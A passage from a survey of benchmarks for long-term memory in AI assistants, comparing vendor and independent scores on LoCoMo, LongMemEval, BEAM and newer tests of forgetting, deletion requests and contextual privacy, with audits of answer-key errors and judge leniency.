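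Companies that sell memory systems report many of the highest figures. Mem0 gives its own product 92.5% on LoCoMo and 94.4% on LongMemEval. Supermemory (2026) advertised 97% on LongMemEval-S in May, labelled "Recall@20 with aggregation". In a new run in November, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 answering the questions, it reported 94.0% on LongMemEval-S and 93.0% on LoCoMo. Mem0's leaderboard includes a claim of 96.1% on LoCoMo for a product called ZeroMemory, and Mem0 warns there that vendors dispute several of the listed numbers.

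Wang compares such claims with OmniMemEval, a project that re-tested 14 systems with GPT-4.1-mini writing all the answers. Five of them illustrate the range:

| System | LoCoMo, developer's best | LoCoMo, re-test | LongMemEval-S, developer's best | LongMemEval-S, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 93.1% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 80.4% |
| Hindsight | 92.0% | 82.0% | 94.6% | 72.2% |
| Mem0 | 92.5% | 77.7% | 94.4% | 56.0% |
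| MemMachine | 91.7% | 73.9% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Zep | 94.7% | 63.8% | 90.2% | 79.8% |

Part of the difference comes from the answering model. Zep got its own figures with GPT-5.4 and Mem0 with GPT-5, both stronger than the GPT-4.1-mini used in the re-test. But the model doesn't explain all of it, because EverMemOS and MemMachine had also used GPT-4.1-mini for their own LoCoMo scores and still scored about 10 and 18 points lower in the re-test. The re-test may also not be neutral. MemOS ranked first on both benchmarks, with 88.8% and 89.2%, and Wang cites the same source for MemOS as for OmniMemEval.

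Wang's own system, Mnemon, shows how much a better answering model can raise the score. It got 83.8% on LongMemEval-S with GPT-4.1-mini, and 93.4% when Wang switched to a reasoning model from DeepSeek and kept the stored memory and the judge the same.

The choice of judge also affects scores. *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026) compares seven systems that share one answering model. The top system, the paper's own BiDE-Mem, scored 84.6% on LongMemEval-S with one judge and 88.4% with another, and the runner-up's score changed by six points. *MemStrata* (2026) reports an even larger spread on LoCoMo. Its title gives 90.91%, under what it calls source-aware accuracy, while its results table gives 78.25% as the primary result.

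LoCoMo's conversations are also short by current standards, so a model can read them in full. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered 84.2% of the questions correctly with the full conversation in its prompt, no memory system and no extended reasoning. It got 94.2% on single-hop questions, 80.9% on multi-hop, 72.6% on temporal and 45.8% on open-domain. Recalling a stated fact from a conversation of this length is nearly solved, and most of the remaining errors are on questions that involve dates, combining facts or making inferences.

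The best systems have little room left to improve their scores on either test. *We audited LoCoMo*, by penfieldlabs, found errors in 6.4% of the answer key, which makes small differences between scores in the nineties hard to interpret. On LongMemEval-S, *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reports that strong memory systems now score higher than GPT-4o did when it was given the evidence sessions directly. The paper attributes this to the marked evidence sometimes lacking information the answer needs, so GPT-4o's score in that condition is not an upper bound.

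### Longer conversations and standing instructions: BEAM

Researchers have responded with harder tests. *Locomo-Plus*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, adds cases in which an earlier remark should affect a later reply even though no one asks about it. *Beyond a Million Tokens*, by Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), introduces BEAM, which keeps the question format but makes the histories much longer and the questions more varied.

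BEAM has 100 conversations, each between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long. Tavakoli and colleagues argue that histories stitched together from unrelated chats are too easy, because sudden changes of topic make the relevant part stand out. Each BEAM conversation instead follows one imaginary user through a continuous story. A model first writes a plan that includes the user's personality, family, friends and a timeline. Later steps turn the plan into user messages, assistant replies and follow-up questions. The longest conversations use ten connected plans, for example three for preparing a trip abroad, five for the trip and two for looking back on it.

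Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. Seven of the abilities come from earlier benchmarks. The three new ones are putting events in order, noticing contradictions and following instructions over a long conversation.

The last of these is particularly relevant to standing agreements. Suppose a user says early on, "Always give me temperatures in Celsius", and much later asks how hot the oven should be for bread. The answer should be in Celsius, although the question doesn't mention the instruction. As in the Spanish homework example, the assistant has to act on an agreement rather than recite it. BEAM tests this with two questions per conversation, both asked after the history ends, so it can't show whether an assistant followed an instruction throughout.

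Human annotators split the ideal answer into "nuggets", each of which the response must get right. An LLM judge scores each nugget 0 (not met), 0.5 (half met) or 1 (fully met), and the response's score is the average.

Event ordering uses a different measure, Kendall's tau-b. When there are no ties, it equals the number of event pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a response lists three events but swaps two neighbouring ones, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is not, so the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

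The original scores were low. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.242 on the 100,000-token conversations and 0.122 on the 10-million-token ones, where it could read only the latest part of each conversation. LIGHT, the memory system that Tavakoli and colleagues built, did best with Llama 4 Maverick, scoring 0.358 and 0.266 at those lengths. Instruction-following scores at 100,000 tokens ranged from 0.275 to 0.425 across all models and methods. No model or method scored above 0.053 on contradictions at any length.

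The abstention scores follow the same pattern as those on LoCoMo's adversarial questions. On the shortest conversations, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.200 when given the whole conversation and 0.800 when given only five retrieved exchanges. Two of the other three models also scored higher with less text, while Gemini scored 0.800 either way.

Scores have risen since then, though less than on the older tests. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 answering, Supermemory reports 0.734 at 100,000 tokens and 0.672 at one million. Mem0 reports 64.1% at one million and 48.6% at 10 million. Wang reports scores of 43.3 to 59.8 for the 11 systems that OmniMemEval tested at the greatest length. Better answering models account for some of the progress. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* reports that a deliberately simple memory system with Gemini 3 Flash beats LIGHT's best result at 100,000 tokens by 13.8 points, and attributes the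 lead to the stronger model.

A high score on LoCoMo does not guarantee a high score on BEAM. Mnemon had the highest LoCoMo score of the 15 systems Wang compared, but came tenth out of 12 on BEAM's 100,000-token conversations. Wang designed it mainly to find the records that answer a particular question, while BEAM also tests whether systems can summarize, handle contradictions and remember instructions. When Wang removed an index that listed topics, changed facts and standing instructions, the BEAM score fell by 6.2 points and the LoCoMo score by only 2.5. The index had improved instruction following, among other abilities, which makes sense because a search based on the question tends to miss old instructions.

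### From users to workplaces: LongMemEval-V2

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests what an AI agent has learned from using particular websites, including a shop, a forum and an office management system. Despite its name, it is not a longer version of LongMemEval. The history consists of records of earlier tasks, with the pages the agent saw and the actions it took. The small version has 100 of these records, or about 25 million tokens, and the medium version has around 500 records, or about 115 million tokens.

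The 451 questions cover five kinds of experience:

- where things are on a page
- how the site changes after an action
- the steps in a common task
- recurring problems, which the researchers call "gotchas"
- assumptions that hold on other sites but not on this one

Human experts wrote the questions so that general knowledge wouldn't be enough, and the best model without the records got only 14.1%.

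The scoring separates memory from answering more cleanly than older tests. For each question, a memory system reads the records and returns at most 200,000 tokens of evidence, and the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes all the answers. A standard search averaged 48.5% across the two versions. The best result in the paper, 72.5%, came from storing the records as files and letting a coding agent search them, which took about two minutes per question. That method scored 74.9% on the small version, on which Supermemory now reports 84.0%.

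Wu, Ji and colleagues say that a good memory should make an agent like "an experienced colleague". Their test covers the part of that experience that comes from knowing the office software. The histories contain no conversations with a user, so they can't include promises the agent made to one.

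## Audits: scoring errors and what the question format leaves out

A score of 93% on LoCoMo is meaningful only if the reference answers are right and the judge can recognise a match. Several groups, some with a product or a rival test to promote, checked both in 2026 and found enough errors to make small differences between systems meaningless. Correcting these errors would not fix a larger problem, which is that most of the questions have nothing to do with trust, commitments or forgetting.

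### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

penfieldlabs, which has also proposed a benchmark of its own, compared LoCoMo's reference answers with the conversations and found 99 errors in 1,540 questions. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB". In the conversation, the speaker only says "this beauty", and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The exact model appears only in a search string for finding the picture, which memory systems never receive. Another answer takes "last Saturday", said on a Thursday, to mean a Sunday. A further 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

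The 6.4% error rate doesn't cover the adversarial category, because the 1,540 questions leave it out, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) confirms. The rate looks about right for the other categories, since *LazyMem* (2026) reports 19 wrong reference answers in a separate check of 314 questions (6.1%).

If the judge marked strictly by the key, a system with perfect memory would get 1,441 of the 1,540 questions right, or 93.57%. Some published scores are higher. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* advertises 94.7%, or about 1,458 correct answers. At least 17 of those must be on questions with a faulty key, and probably many more. A system that got 95% of the sound questions right would need credit on 89 of the 99 faulty ones to reach Zep's score.

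A system can get that credit if it gives the same wrong answer as the key, such as "Sunday", or if the judge accepts an answer that doesn't match the key, such as "a red sports car" for the Ferrari. Neither is cheating, and the second can be fair. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the conversation pointed to Saturday but the reference answer gave a different day. Two human graders marked "Saturday" wrong, while an LLM judge with access to the evidence marked it right. The usual LoCoMo judge is given only the question, the reference and the answer, so it can't correct the key like this. Above about 93%, a higher score is no longer good evidence of better memory.

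### Is the judge too lenient?

penfieldlabs also wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and gave these to GPT-4o-mini, using the judging instructions from published evaluations. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date. But it accepted 62.81% of answers that had the right topic and none of the details. In the pottery example, that would be like accepting "you signed up for some sort of evening activity". A system that finds the right conversation but can't extract the fact could do rather well.

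penfieldlabs concludes that differences between scores smaller than 63% can't be interpreted. This goes too far. The 63% is the pass rate for answers written to fool the judge, and real systems don't answer every question that way.

*LazyMem* checked how ordinary answers were scored and found the opposite problem. Three annotators reviewed 3,768 verdicts on LoCoMo answers from 12 methods and found 294 wrong. In 293 of these, the judge had rejected a correct answer, often because of its wording or because it gave a date as "last week". Of the roughly 2,200 answers the judge accepted, only one was wrong. Errors on LongMemEval were less frequent and nearly balanced, with 18 verdicts too strict and 16 too lenient out of 1,300.

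The two studies used different judge models and instructions, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a developer's page about its own memory system, reports a score of 77.9% with a lenient judge and 73.8% with a strict one. Changing only the judge model can have a smaller effect. *EvalMem* reports that replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-4o as the judge moved the average scores of seven systems on LoCoMo by at most 0.6 points and did not change their ranking.

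Partial credit is harder to judge. In *A-TMA* (2026), a human and an LLM judge agreed on only 72% of 50 LoCoMo answers when "partially correct" was an option. Most disagreements involved relative dates or answers missing a detail.

### The dispute between Zep and Mem0

Zep and Mem0 sell competing memory systems. In April 2025, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mem0* that Mem0's basic product scored 66.88% on LoCoMo, a version that also stored relationships between people and things scored 68.44%, and Zep scored 65.99%. They also advertised a 26% improvement over ChatGPT's memory, which scored 52.90%. *26% accuracy boost* points out that this is a relative improvement and that the gap was 14 percentage points.

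Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* responded that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly. Zep said Mem0 had labelled both speakers as the user, so the messages appeared to come from one person whose identity changed with every message. Zep also said Mem0 had put the dates in the message text instead of in the field Zep provides for them. Both mistakes could plausibly lower accuracy. Zep's third complaint was that Mem0 ran searches one after another, which affects only speed. Zep's own run scored 75.14%.

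According to Atlan's *Zep vs Mem0*, Zep originally claimed 84%. Mem0 replied that Zep had wrongly included adversarial questions and that the correct figure was 58.44%, and Zep then settled on 75.14%. Zep acknowledges on its page that it had miscalculated. Including adversarial questions could account for the whole gap between 58.44% and 84%, since that is the increase from counting 394 correct adversarial answers while still dividing by 1,540.

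By mid-2025, Zep's product had four different scores on the same questions, all from companies with a stake in the result. The dispute shows that setting up a competitor's software badly, even by accident, can change scores by more than the differences the test is supposed to measure. It doesn't establish which product has the better memory. Zep also called LoCoMo too short and full of errors and said it preferred LongMemEval, but it now advertises its scores on both.

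Zep and Mem0 agreed to leave out the adversarial questions. Chhikara and colleagues say that these questions had no reference answers, and Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, found that 444 of the 446 answers are blank. Tanguturi also found that a scoring script distributed by Mem0 marks every response to a question with a blank answer as wrong, even a proper refusal. The developer AutoMem found the opposite error in its own script, which had been giving it 100% on these questions.

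Questions with blank answers can still be scored, and Maharana and colleagues had scored refusals in 2024. Without these questions, a system never gets credit on LoCoMo for admitting that it doesn't know.

Suppose a system can't tell whether a question has an answer, and each response is scored as right or wrong. Let a be the share of questions with no answer and p the chance that the system's guess is right if there is one. Guessing scores (1 − a)p on average and declining scores a, so the scoring favors guessing when p is greater than a / (1 − a). On the full LoCoMo, a is 22.5%, so p must exceed about 29%. On LongMemEval, a is 6%, so p must exceed about 6.4%. The 1,540 LoCoMo questions that everyone reports all have answers, so any guess with a chance of being right is better than declining.

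### Simple baselines and small samples

In Mem0's own 2025 experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 72.90%, with no memory system and the full conversation in its prompt. That was 4.5 points more than it scored with Mem0's best version. Chhikara and colleagues defended Mem0 on its speed and lower token use, which are good reasons to buy a memory system but don't show that it improves recall. The basic version needed about 1,800 tokens per question instead of 26,000, and the slowest 5% of its responses took at least 1.4 seconds instead of 17.

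The best systems have since overtaken the full-context baseline, at least with smaller answering models, and so has a plain search. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the original conversation into overlapping 256-token passages. For each question they retrieved the 128 closest matches, and a second model picked the best 15. With GPT-4.1-mini answering, this scored 93.70% on LoCoMo, compared with 80.60% for the full conversation and 93.05% for the best of 12 memory systems.

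Plain search had looked much worse in 2025 because Chhikara and colleagues gave the model only one or two passages at a time. Their best result with plain search was about 61%, while Bao and colleagues got 89.07% with the same answering model, GPT-4o-mini. Some earlier evidence for elaborate memory systems therefore came from comparisons with a weak version of plain search.

penfieldlabs argues that LongMemEval-S is a test of the context window because its histories fit into one. Tanguturi goes further and says that a model with a large enough window passes without any memory system. In the results Bao and colleagues report, however, GPT-4.1-mini scores only 65.6% on LongMemEval with the full history, and 87.53% with their search. Selecting the right material still helps a model of that size, even when everything fits.

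The samples are also small. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions but only ten conversations. If the questions were independent, a score of 93% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points. The true margin is probably wider, since a system that handles one conversation badly may get dozens of questions wrong. For the 96 open-domain questions, a score of 75% has a margin of nearly nine points. Penfield, in *Proposal*, reports that 56% of comparisons between systems on individual categories are indistinguishable from noise. Bao and colleagues' system leads the other memory systems on LongMemEval by 0.13 points, which is less than one question out of 500.

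Published scores often come with a much smaller margin, such as "66.88 ± 0.15". This margin shows how much the score varied when Chhikara and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times on the same questions. It doesn't indicate how the system would do on ten other conversations.

### What the questions cover

Fixing the answer key, the judge and the baselines would give a more accurate measure of recall. The table shows how far each task in the three classic tests goes beyond recall. "Partial" means the task measures something the quality requires, and "slight" means it measures something loosely related.

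| Test | Task or question type | Trust | The assistant's own commitments | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSC | Predicting the human's message | None | None | None |
| MSC | References to earlier topics in live chats | None | Slight: the bot keeps the same biography | None |
| MSC | Engagingness ratings | Slight: people enjoy the bot | None | None |
| LoCoMo | Single-hop, multi-hop, temporal and open-domain questions | None | None | None |
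| LoCoMo | Adversarial questions | Partial: not inventing an answer | None | None |
| LoCoMo | Event summarization | None | None | None |
| LoCoMo | Continuing the conversation | None | Slight: the speaker stays in character | None |
| LongMemEval | Single-session user, multi-session and temporal questions | None | None | None |
| LongMemEval | Single-session assistant questions | None | Partial: recalling what the assistant said | None |
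| LongMemEval | Preference questions | None | Slight: acting on what the user likes | None |
| LongMemEval | Knowledge updates | None | None | Partial: choosing the current fact |
| LongMemEval | Abstention | Partial: admitting that the answer is missing | None | None |

LongMemEval does best, with a partial entry for up to 164 of its 500 questions, although the real number may be lower because the abstention questions overlap with other types. In LoCoMo, only the adversarial questions, which are usually omitted, have a partial entry.

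The questions about what the assistant said deserve more credit than they usually get. An assistant can hardly keep a promise if its memory system stores only what the user said. These questions exposed a real defect in Mem0, which scores just 26.78% on them in the comparison by Bao and colleagues. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* reports 98.2% after an April 2026 redesign that gives facts from the assistant the same weight as facts from the user. However, a system is marked correct for naming the restaurant it recommended in Rome, and no question checks whether it did something it had said it would do.

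Testing abstention is also useful, since an assistant that invents shared memories doesn't deserve much trust. But whether a user's trust is well calibrated depends on what they do with the answers. Knowledge-update questions come closest to testing forgetting, but Bao and colleagues' search method scores 91.03% on them without ever deleting anything.

Tanguturi classifies the tests differently, using seven properties of what the paper calls continuity, such as handling updates and surviving a restart. LoCoMo gets partial credit for two and LongMemEval for none. This seems too harsh on LongMemEval, whose knowledge-update questions get no credit because the test doesn't shut the system down and restart it. Tanguturi's employer, Kenotic Labs, has a rival test and a memory system that scored 96% on that test and 8.8% on part of LoCoMo. Tanguturi takes this gap as evidence that the tests measure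 different properties, but the system may instead be bad at answering questions about facts.

### Why the rest is missing

The most basic limitation is that the conversation history is complete before the tested system receives it. The system took no part in the earlier sessions and made no promises in them.

A test with a fixed history can still check whether a system keeps an agreement. It could put the agreement about Spanish homework into the history, then present an exercise and see whether the system gives away the answer. BEAM does something similar with the user's instructions. The classic tests could have included such cases, so leaving them out was a design choice. But a fixed history can't show which promises a system makes when left to itself, or whether it promises more than it can deliver. The user in a fixed history also can't react to the system being tested. If the system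 gave bad advice in session three, a real user might complain, start checking its answers or leave.

A direct question also reveals that earlier conversations matter. "Which class did I sign up for?" is practically an instruction to search. Some items are less direct: in LongMemEval's preference questions, the user asks for a suggestion and the system must detect that an earlier conversation is relevant, and Li and colleagues removed the obvious verbal link between the earlier remark and the later request. But nearly every item still requires the system to use information from an earlier conversation, or at least to search for it.

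A benchmark in which every question depends on past conversations can't measure whether a system avoids bringing up the past unnecessarily. Most messages in real use don't need the past. The misfire rate is the share of these messages to which the system responds by bringing it up anyway, and it is undefined when the question set contains none of them. A chatbot that mentioned the user's divorce in response to every simple recipe request could still get full marks, because the test includes no such requests.

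Recall benchmarks don't directly reward deleting a stored fact, but keeping it might help answer a later question. Bao and colleagues found support for this when they took an earlier version of Mem0 that could update and delete its notes, and switched both operations off. Its LoCoMo score rose from 67.36% to 69.42%, and its score didn't fall on any question type. However, only 1.9% of the system's decisions had changed or removed stored text, so the gain may reflect a few careless edits more than the value of keeping everything.

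*LazyMem* reports a more direct test on 40 questions. Removing one of the messages needed for an answer lowered accuracy by 59.5 points. Adding one or five irrelevant messages caused no detectable loss, but adding all the surrounding conversation, about 30,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by 35 points. A system can therefore score higher on recall benchmarks by leaving clutter out of the prompt for a particular question, but it gains nothing by deleting that material from storage, because a good search can skip it.

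Developers have responded to this incentive. Mem0's April 2026 redesign stopped the process that writes memories from updating or deleting existing ones, which Mem0 now promotes as a feature. Its LoCoMo score rose from 71.4% to 92.5%, although the redesign also changed several other things. Mem0 admits that an old fact can now appear beside a newer one, and that no widely adopted benchmark scores forgetting directly. The incentive changes only when a test penalises the use of outdated information. According to Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a newer benchmark called Memora records when each fact was valid.

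Finally, no user acts on the answers or bears the consequences of errors. A wrong answer on LoCoMo lowers the score by 1/1,540, whether it concerns the colour of a hallway or a dose of medicine. Weighting questions by seriousness would help, but the score still wouldn't show whether users trust the assistant when they should. Suppose two assistants each get 90 out of 100 answers right. The first warns the user that it is unsure about eight of its ten wrong answers, and the second is confident about everything. Users can much more easily tell when to rely on the first, but a judge that only checks the answers gives both 90%. Scoring the warnings would measure the assistant's calibration, but measuring the user's requires someone to decide whether to act on an answer.

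### The case for testing recall

Designers of recall tests can reasonably reply that an assistant must remember before it can do any of these other things. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) favors even narrower tests. It criticizes LoCoMo for mixing memory with reasoning, for example in a question whose reference answer is "Middle-class or wealthy", and recommends questions that have unambiguous answers and need little or no reasoning. When a system fails such a question, its developers can tell whether it failed to extract, store or find the fact.

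The reply works best for commitments. An assistant with no record of the agreement about Spanish homework can keep it only by luck, so a very low recall score is a warning. But the assistant doesn't need to remember everything, since a one-line note about the agreement is enough to keep it.

The argument mostly fails for forgetting, because a chatbot with no memory never uses withdrawn information from an earlier session. Recall matters only if the chatbot is supposed to forget one thing and keep the rest. Calibrated trust doesn't require good recall either, since a user can learn that a chatbot is forgetful and repeat the important details every time.

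*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests whether memory systems can use what they recall. The systems must write plans, summaries and analyses from evidence spread over many sessions, with misleadingly similar sessions mixed in. Systems that did well on factual questions often did badly on these tasks, even when their search had found the right material.

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) found that the two can even conflict. The study tested whether a model could predict how 14 autobiographers would respond to situations in parts of their books it hadn't seen. A short description of how each autobiographer tended to reason improved the predictions overall, but could interfere with answering questions that needed a specific fact. Gulaya is affiliated with Base Layer, whose software writes such descriptions. Neither study measured trust or promises, so they are evidence only against the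 general assumption that better recall improves everything else.

The practical half of the reply is harder to answer. A recall test can run overnight at modest cost and be repeated after every change to the software. Its scores are comparable because every system gets the same history and the same questions. Once a system's replies can change what the user says next, two systems no longer face the same conversation. A test of promises or trust would have to give up some of that control or find another way to make the comparison fair.

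## Controlled tests of forgetting and restraint

Since 2025, researchers have built tests that take marks away when an assistant uses a memory it should have left alone. They usually call the ability "forgetting", but the word covers four demands that require different behaviour. Suppose a user has talked to the same assistant for a year:

- **Dropping a superseded fact.** The user moved from Leeds to Bristol in May. In June, a request for a nearby dentist should produce dentists in Bristol.
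- **Honouring a request to delete.** The user mentioned applying for a job with a competitor, then wrote, "Please forget I told you that." The assistant should no longer have the information.
- **Keeping information in its setting.** The user discussed an antidepressant while preparing for a doctor's appointment. An email to the landlord about a broken boiler shouldn't mention it.
- **Leaving a memory unspoken out of tact.** The user's father, who loved to cook, died in March. When the user cheerfully asks for a lasagne recipe for a party, the assistant could bring him up accurately and even relevantly, but it should probably just give the recipe.

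Only the deletion request requires erasing the information from storage. The user might need the Leeds address for a tax form, the doctor will ask about the antidepressant again, and the user may want to talk about the father tomorrow. An assistant that erased all of this would be safe but not very useful, so a test of forgetting also has to detect assistants that forget too much.

### Penalizing outdated facts: Memora

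Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, designed the Memora benchmark around facts that keep changing. Their software simulates a user's life over a week, a month or a quarter and logs every change to the user's preferences, activities and goals. Language models then write a conversation for each simulated session. The ten users have an average of 155 sessions in the weekly version and 1,991 in the quarterly one. By the researchers' count, at most two relevant changes precede a LongMemEval question, while a quarterly Memora question follows an average of 14.8 and as many as 94.

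The 600 questions require the assistant to remember (write out the user's current to-do list), reason (work out how much of the user's food budget is left) or recommend (suggest a film the user would like now). Each question has two checklists. Presence criteria list the current information the reply must include, and forgetting criteria list the outdated information it must leave out. Three LLM judges vote on each item, and their verdicts matched those of human annotators 88.3% of the time.

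Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA) combines the two checklists. MPA is the share of presence criteria that the reply meets, FAA is the share of forgetting criteria that it meets, and N is the number of criteria of each kind:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA)), where λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

Suppose a user has four current tasks and has cancelled two others. Then λ = 2 / (4 + 2) = 1/3. A reply with three of the current tasks and one cancelled task has an MPA of 0.75 and an FAA of 0.5, so it scores 0.75 − (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.58. A score that counted only the current tasks would be 0.75.

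FAMA's formula always penalizes omitting a current fact more than repeating an outdated one. Each cancelled task in the reply lowers the score by 1/(N_presence + N_forget), here 1/6, while each missing current task lowers it by 1/N_presence, here 1/4. A reply that lists all six tasks therefore scores 0.67, while one that lists only two current tasks scores 0.50. This weighting seems reasonable for to-do lists, but much less so for something like an ex-partner's name.

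The table shows FAMA scores out of 100 for one model without a memory system and four memory systems:

| System | Remembering, weekly | Remembering, quarterly | Recommending, weekly | Recommending, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 25.3 | 23.4 | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 40.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 39.1 | 48.9 | 33.9 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 45.6 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 52.6 | 38.5 |

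On reasoning questions, no system scored above 30 in the weekly version or 11 in the quarterly one. The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so some of their low scores may be due more to that old, small model than to their memory.

Uddin and colleagues measured the effect of the forgetting criteria by comparing total scores on the three tasks, out of 300, with and without the penalty. The penalty lowered the memory systems' scores by an average of 18.2 points in the weekly version and 29.5 in the quarterly one, which suggests that outdated facts piled up in storage. For models with neither a memory system nor extended reasoning, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8. The longer histories no longer fit in these models' context windows, so they had lost the outdated facts along with many current ones rather than become better at forgetting.

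The researchers also read 25 faulty recommendations and traced 16 of them to outdated preferences. In one case, a user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary novels, but the system suggested a historical biography.

About a fifth of the changes in Memora are deletions, in which the user withdraws something such as a preference or a document. This is close to a deletion request, but the judges see only the replies, so a system that kept every deleted item but never mentioned any of them would get full marks.

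### Changes that nobody announces: HorizonBench

Memora's users say what has changed, but people often don't in real life. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users who mention a life event without saying how it changed their preferences. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct advice. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model must choose the most suitable of five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

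All 25 models in the main experiment chose the outdated reply in more than 25% of their errors, the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options. The average was 29.2%, and the excess was statistically significant for 23 of the models. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects were small but consistent across models. In a version with shorter histories, where the preference had come up within the past two weeks, the outdated reply accounted for 47.7% of errors.

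The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores below chance are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without seeing the history, which removed any question whose right answer looked appealing on its own.

A further experiment on 200 questions tested whether models failed to find the evidence or failed to understand it. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. With only the relevant conversations, they scored 27.0% and 58.0%, so irrelevant conversations weren't causing the failures. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. Standard keyword search didn't help much either. It found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of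 questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size, because users discussing a promotion rarely mention how they like to discuss philosophy.

It is less clear that an assistant should make such inferences on its own. To make the simulation realistic, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about experiences they had planned. Only 17.5% of these experiences were followed by a large shift in two to five of the six preferences the person had linked to each one, so it would be sensible most of the time to stick with what the user last said. But changed preferences make up 59% of the HorizonBench questions.

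The simulated events give fairly strong hints. When three annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Still, a thoughtful assistant might ask the new chief executive whether they want to talk the matter through or get a straight answer, and the multiple-choice format doesn't allow that. HorizonBench is good evidence that models are slow to revise their picture of a user, but it can't show how readily they should revise it.

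### Which tests include deletion requests?

Nobody asks the assistant to delete anything in either HorizonBench or MemoryAgentBench. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) describes MemoryAgentBench as testing "selective forgetting" among other abilities. In the forgetting tasks, the system reads a long list of numbered facts about the world, some of which contradict earlier ones, and is told that a higher number means a newer fact. It then answers questions such as which country a tool comes from, or where somebody's spouse died, which requires combining several facts.

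The best model, GPT-5-mini, correctly answered 78% of the single-fact questions but only 28% of those that combined facts. Most of the memory systems did far worse. Mem0, for example, scored 18% on single-fact questions and 2% on combined ones. The length of the lists explains much of the difficulty. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 100% on single-fact questions and 80% on combined ones when the lists were 6,000 tokens long, but only 61% and 14% when they were 32,000 tokens long.

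These scores are hard to interpret as measures of forgetting. The older fact in each pair is true and the newer one is invented, so a wrong answer may come from the model's general knowledge rather than the list. As with LongMemEval's knowledge updates, a system can also get full marks without deleting anything, in this case by comparing the numbers.

*MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes deletion requests. It has 2,006 questions about 403 short sets of conversations in which a user states, corrects or withdraws information. In a typical deletion case, the user shares a temporary credential and some other fact, then asks the assistant to forget only the credential. Later questions check whether the assistant reveals the credential, which the researchers call leakage, and whether it still knows the other fact. The conversations appear either directly before the question or scattered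 through a history of about 61,000 tokens.

Leakage and accuracy have to be read together:

| System | Leakage | Correct answers on deletion cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, conversations directly before the question | 9.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, conversations directly before the question | 23.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long history | 26.8% | 73.5% |
| MemOS | 22.0% | 77.0% |
| Mem0 | 13.5% | 58.0% |
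| Temp-LoRA | 16.5% | 10.3% |

Temp-LoRA, which trains the conversation into the model's weights, leaks less than Claude does, but it retains almost nothing. Mem0 also leaks less than MemOS but answers far fewer questions correctly. (Some of the MemOS developers also helped build the test.) A low leakage rate is impressive only if the system still remembers what the user wanted it to keep. The main results don't report excessive forgetting separately, so it shows up only as lower accuracy.

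Some MemOps questions reward a system for remembering what it was supposed to forget. They ask which message triggered a change, or what a memory contained at each stage, and the answer key cites the user's exact words. A system that had erased both the credential and the message containing it would have trouble answering them. An assistant can record that a deletion took place without keeping the deleted value, but MemOps doesn't clearly separate remembering the deletion from remembering the value.

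*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) covers only such requests and divides them into six types, including requests to forget a single fact, a combination of facts, or a conclusion the assistant has drawn from other facts. If an assistant has worked out that a user is pregnant from questions about vitamins and a cancelled wine tasting, deleting the note "user is pregnant" achieves little, because the assistant can work it out again. Deleting the evidence would be more effective but might remove things the user wants the assistant to remember. For requests to forget a conclusion, the benchmark checks only whether the conclusion is gone, not whether the facts behind it survive.

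### Information outside its setting: CIMemories

The problem with the antidepressant in the landlord example is where the information would end up, since it is still current and the user doesn't want it deleted. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, addresses such cases. It holds that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. As *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarizes it, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on people's roles, the purpose and the governing norms, not on a simple division between public and private. A patient tells a doctor about a drug so that the doctor can treat them. Passing this on to a specialist fits that purpose, but passing it on to a landlord does not, even if the patient never said it was a secret.

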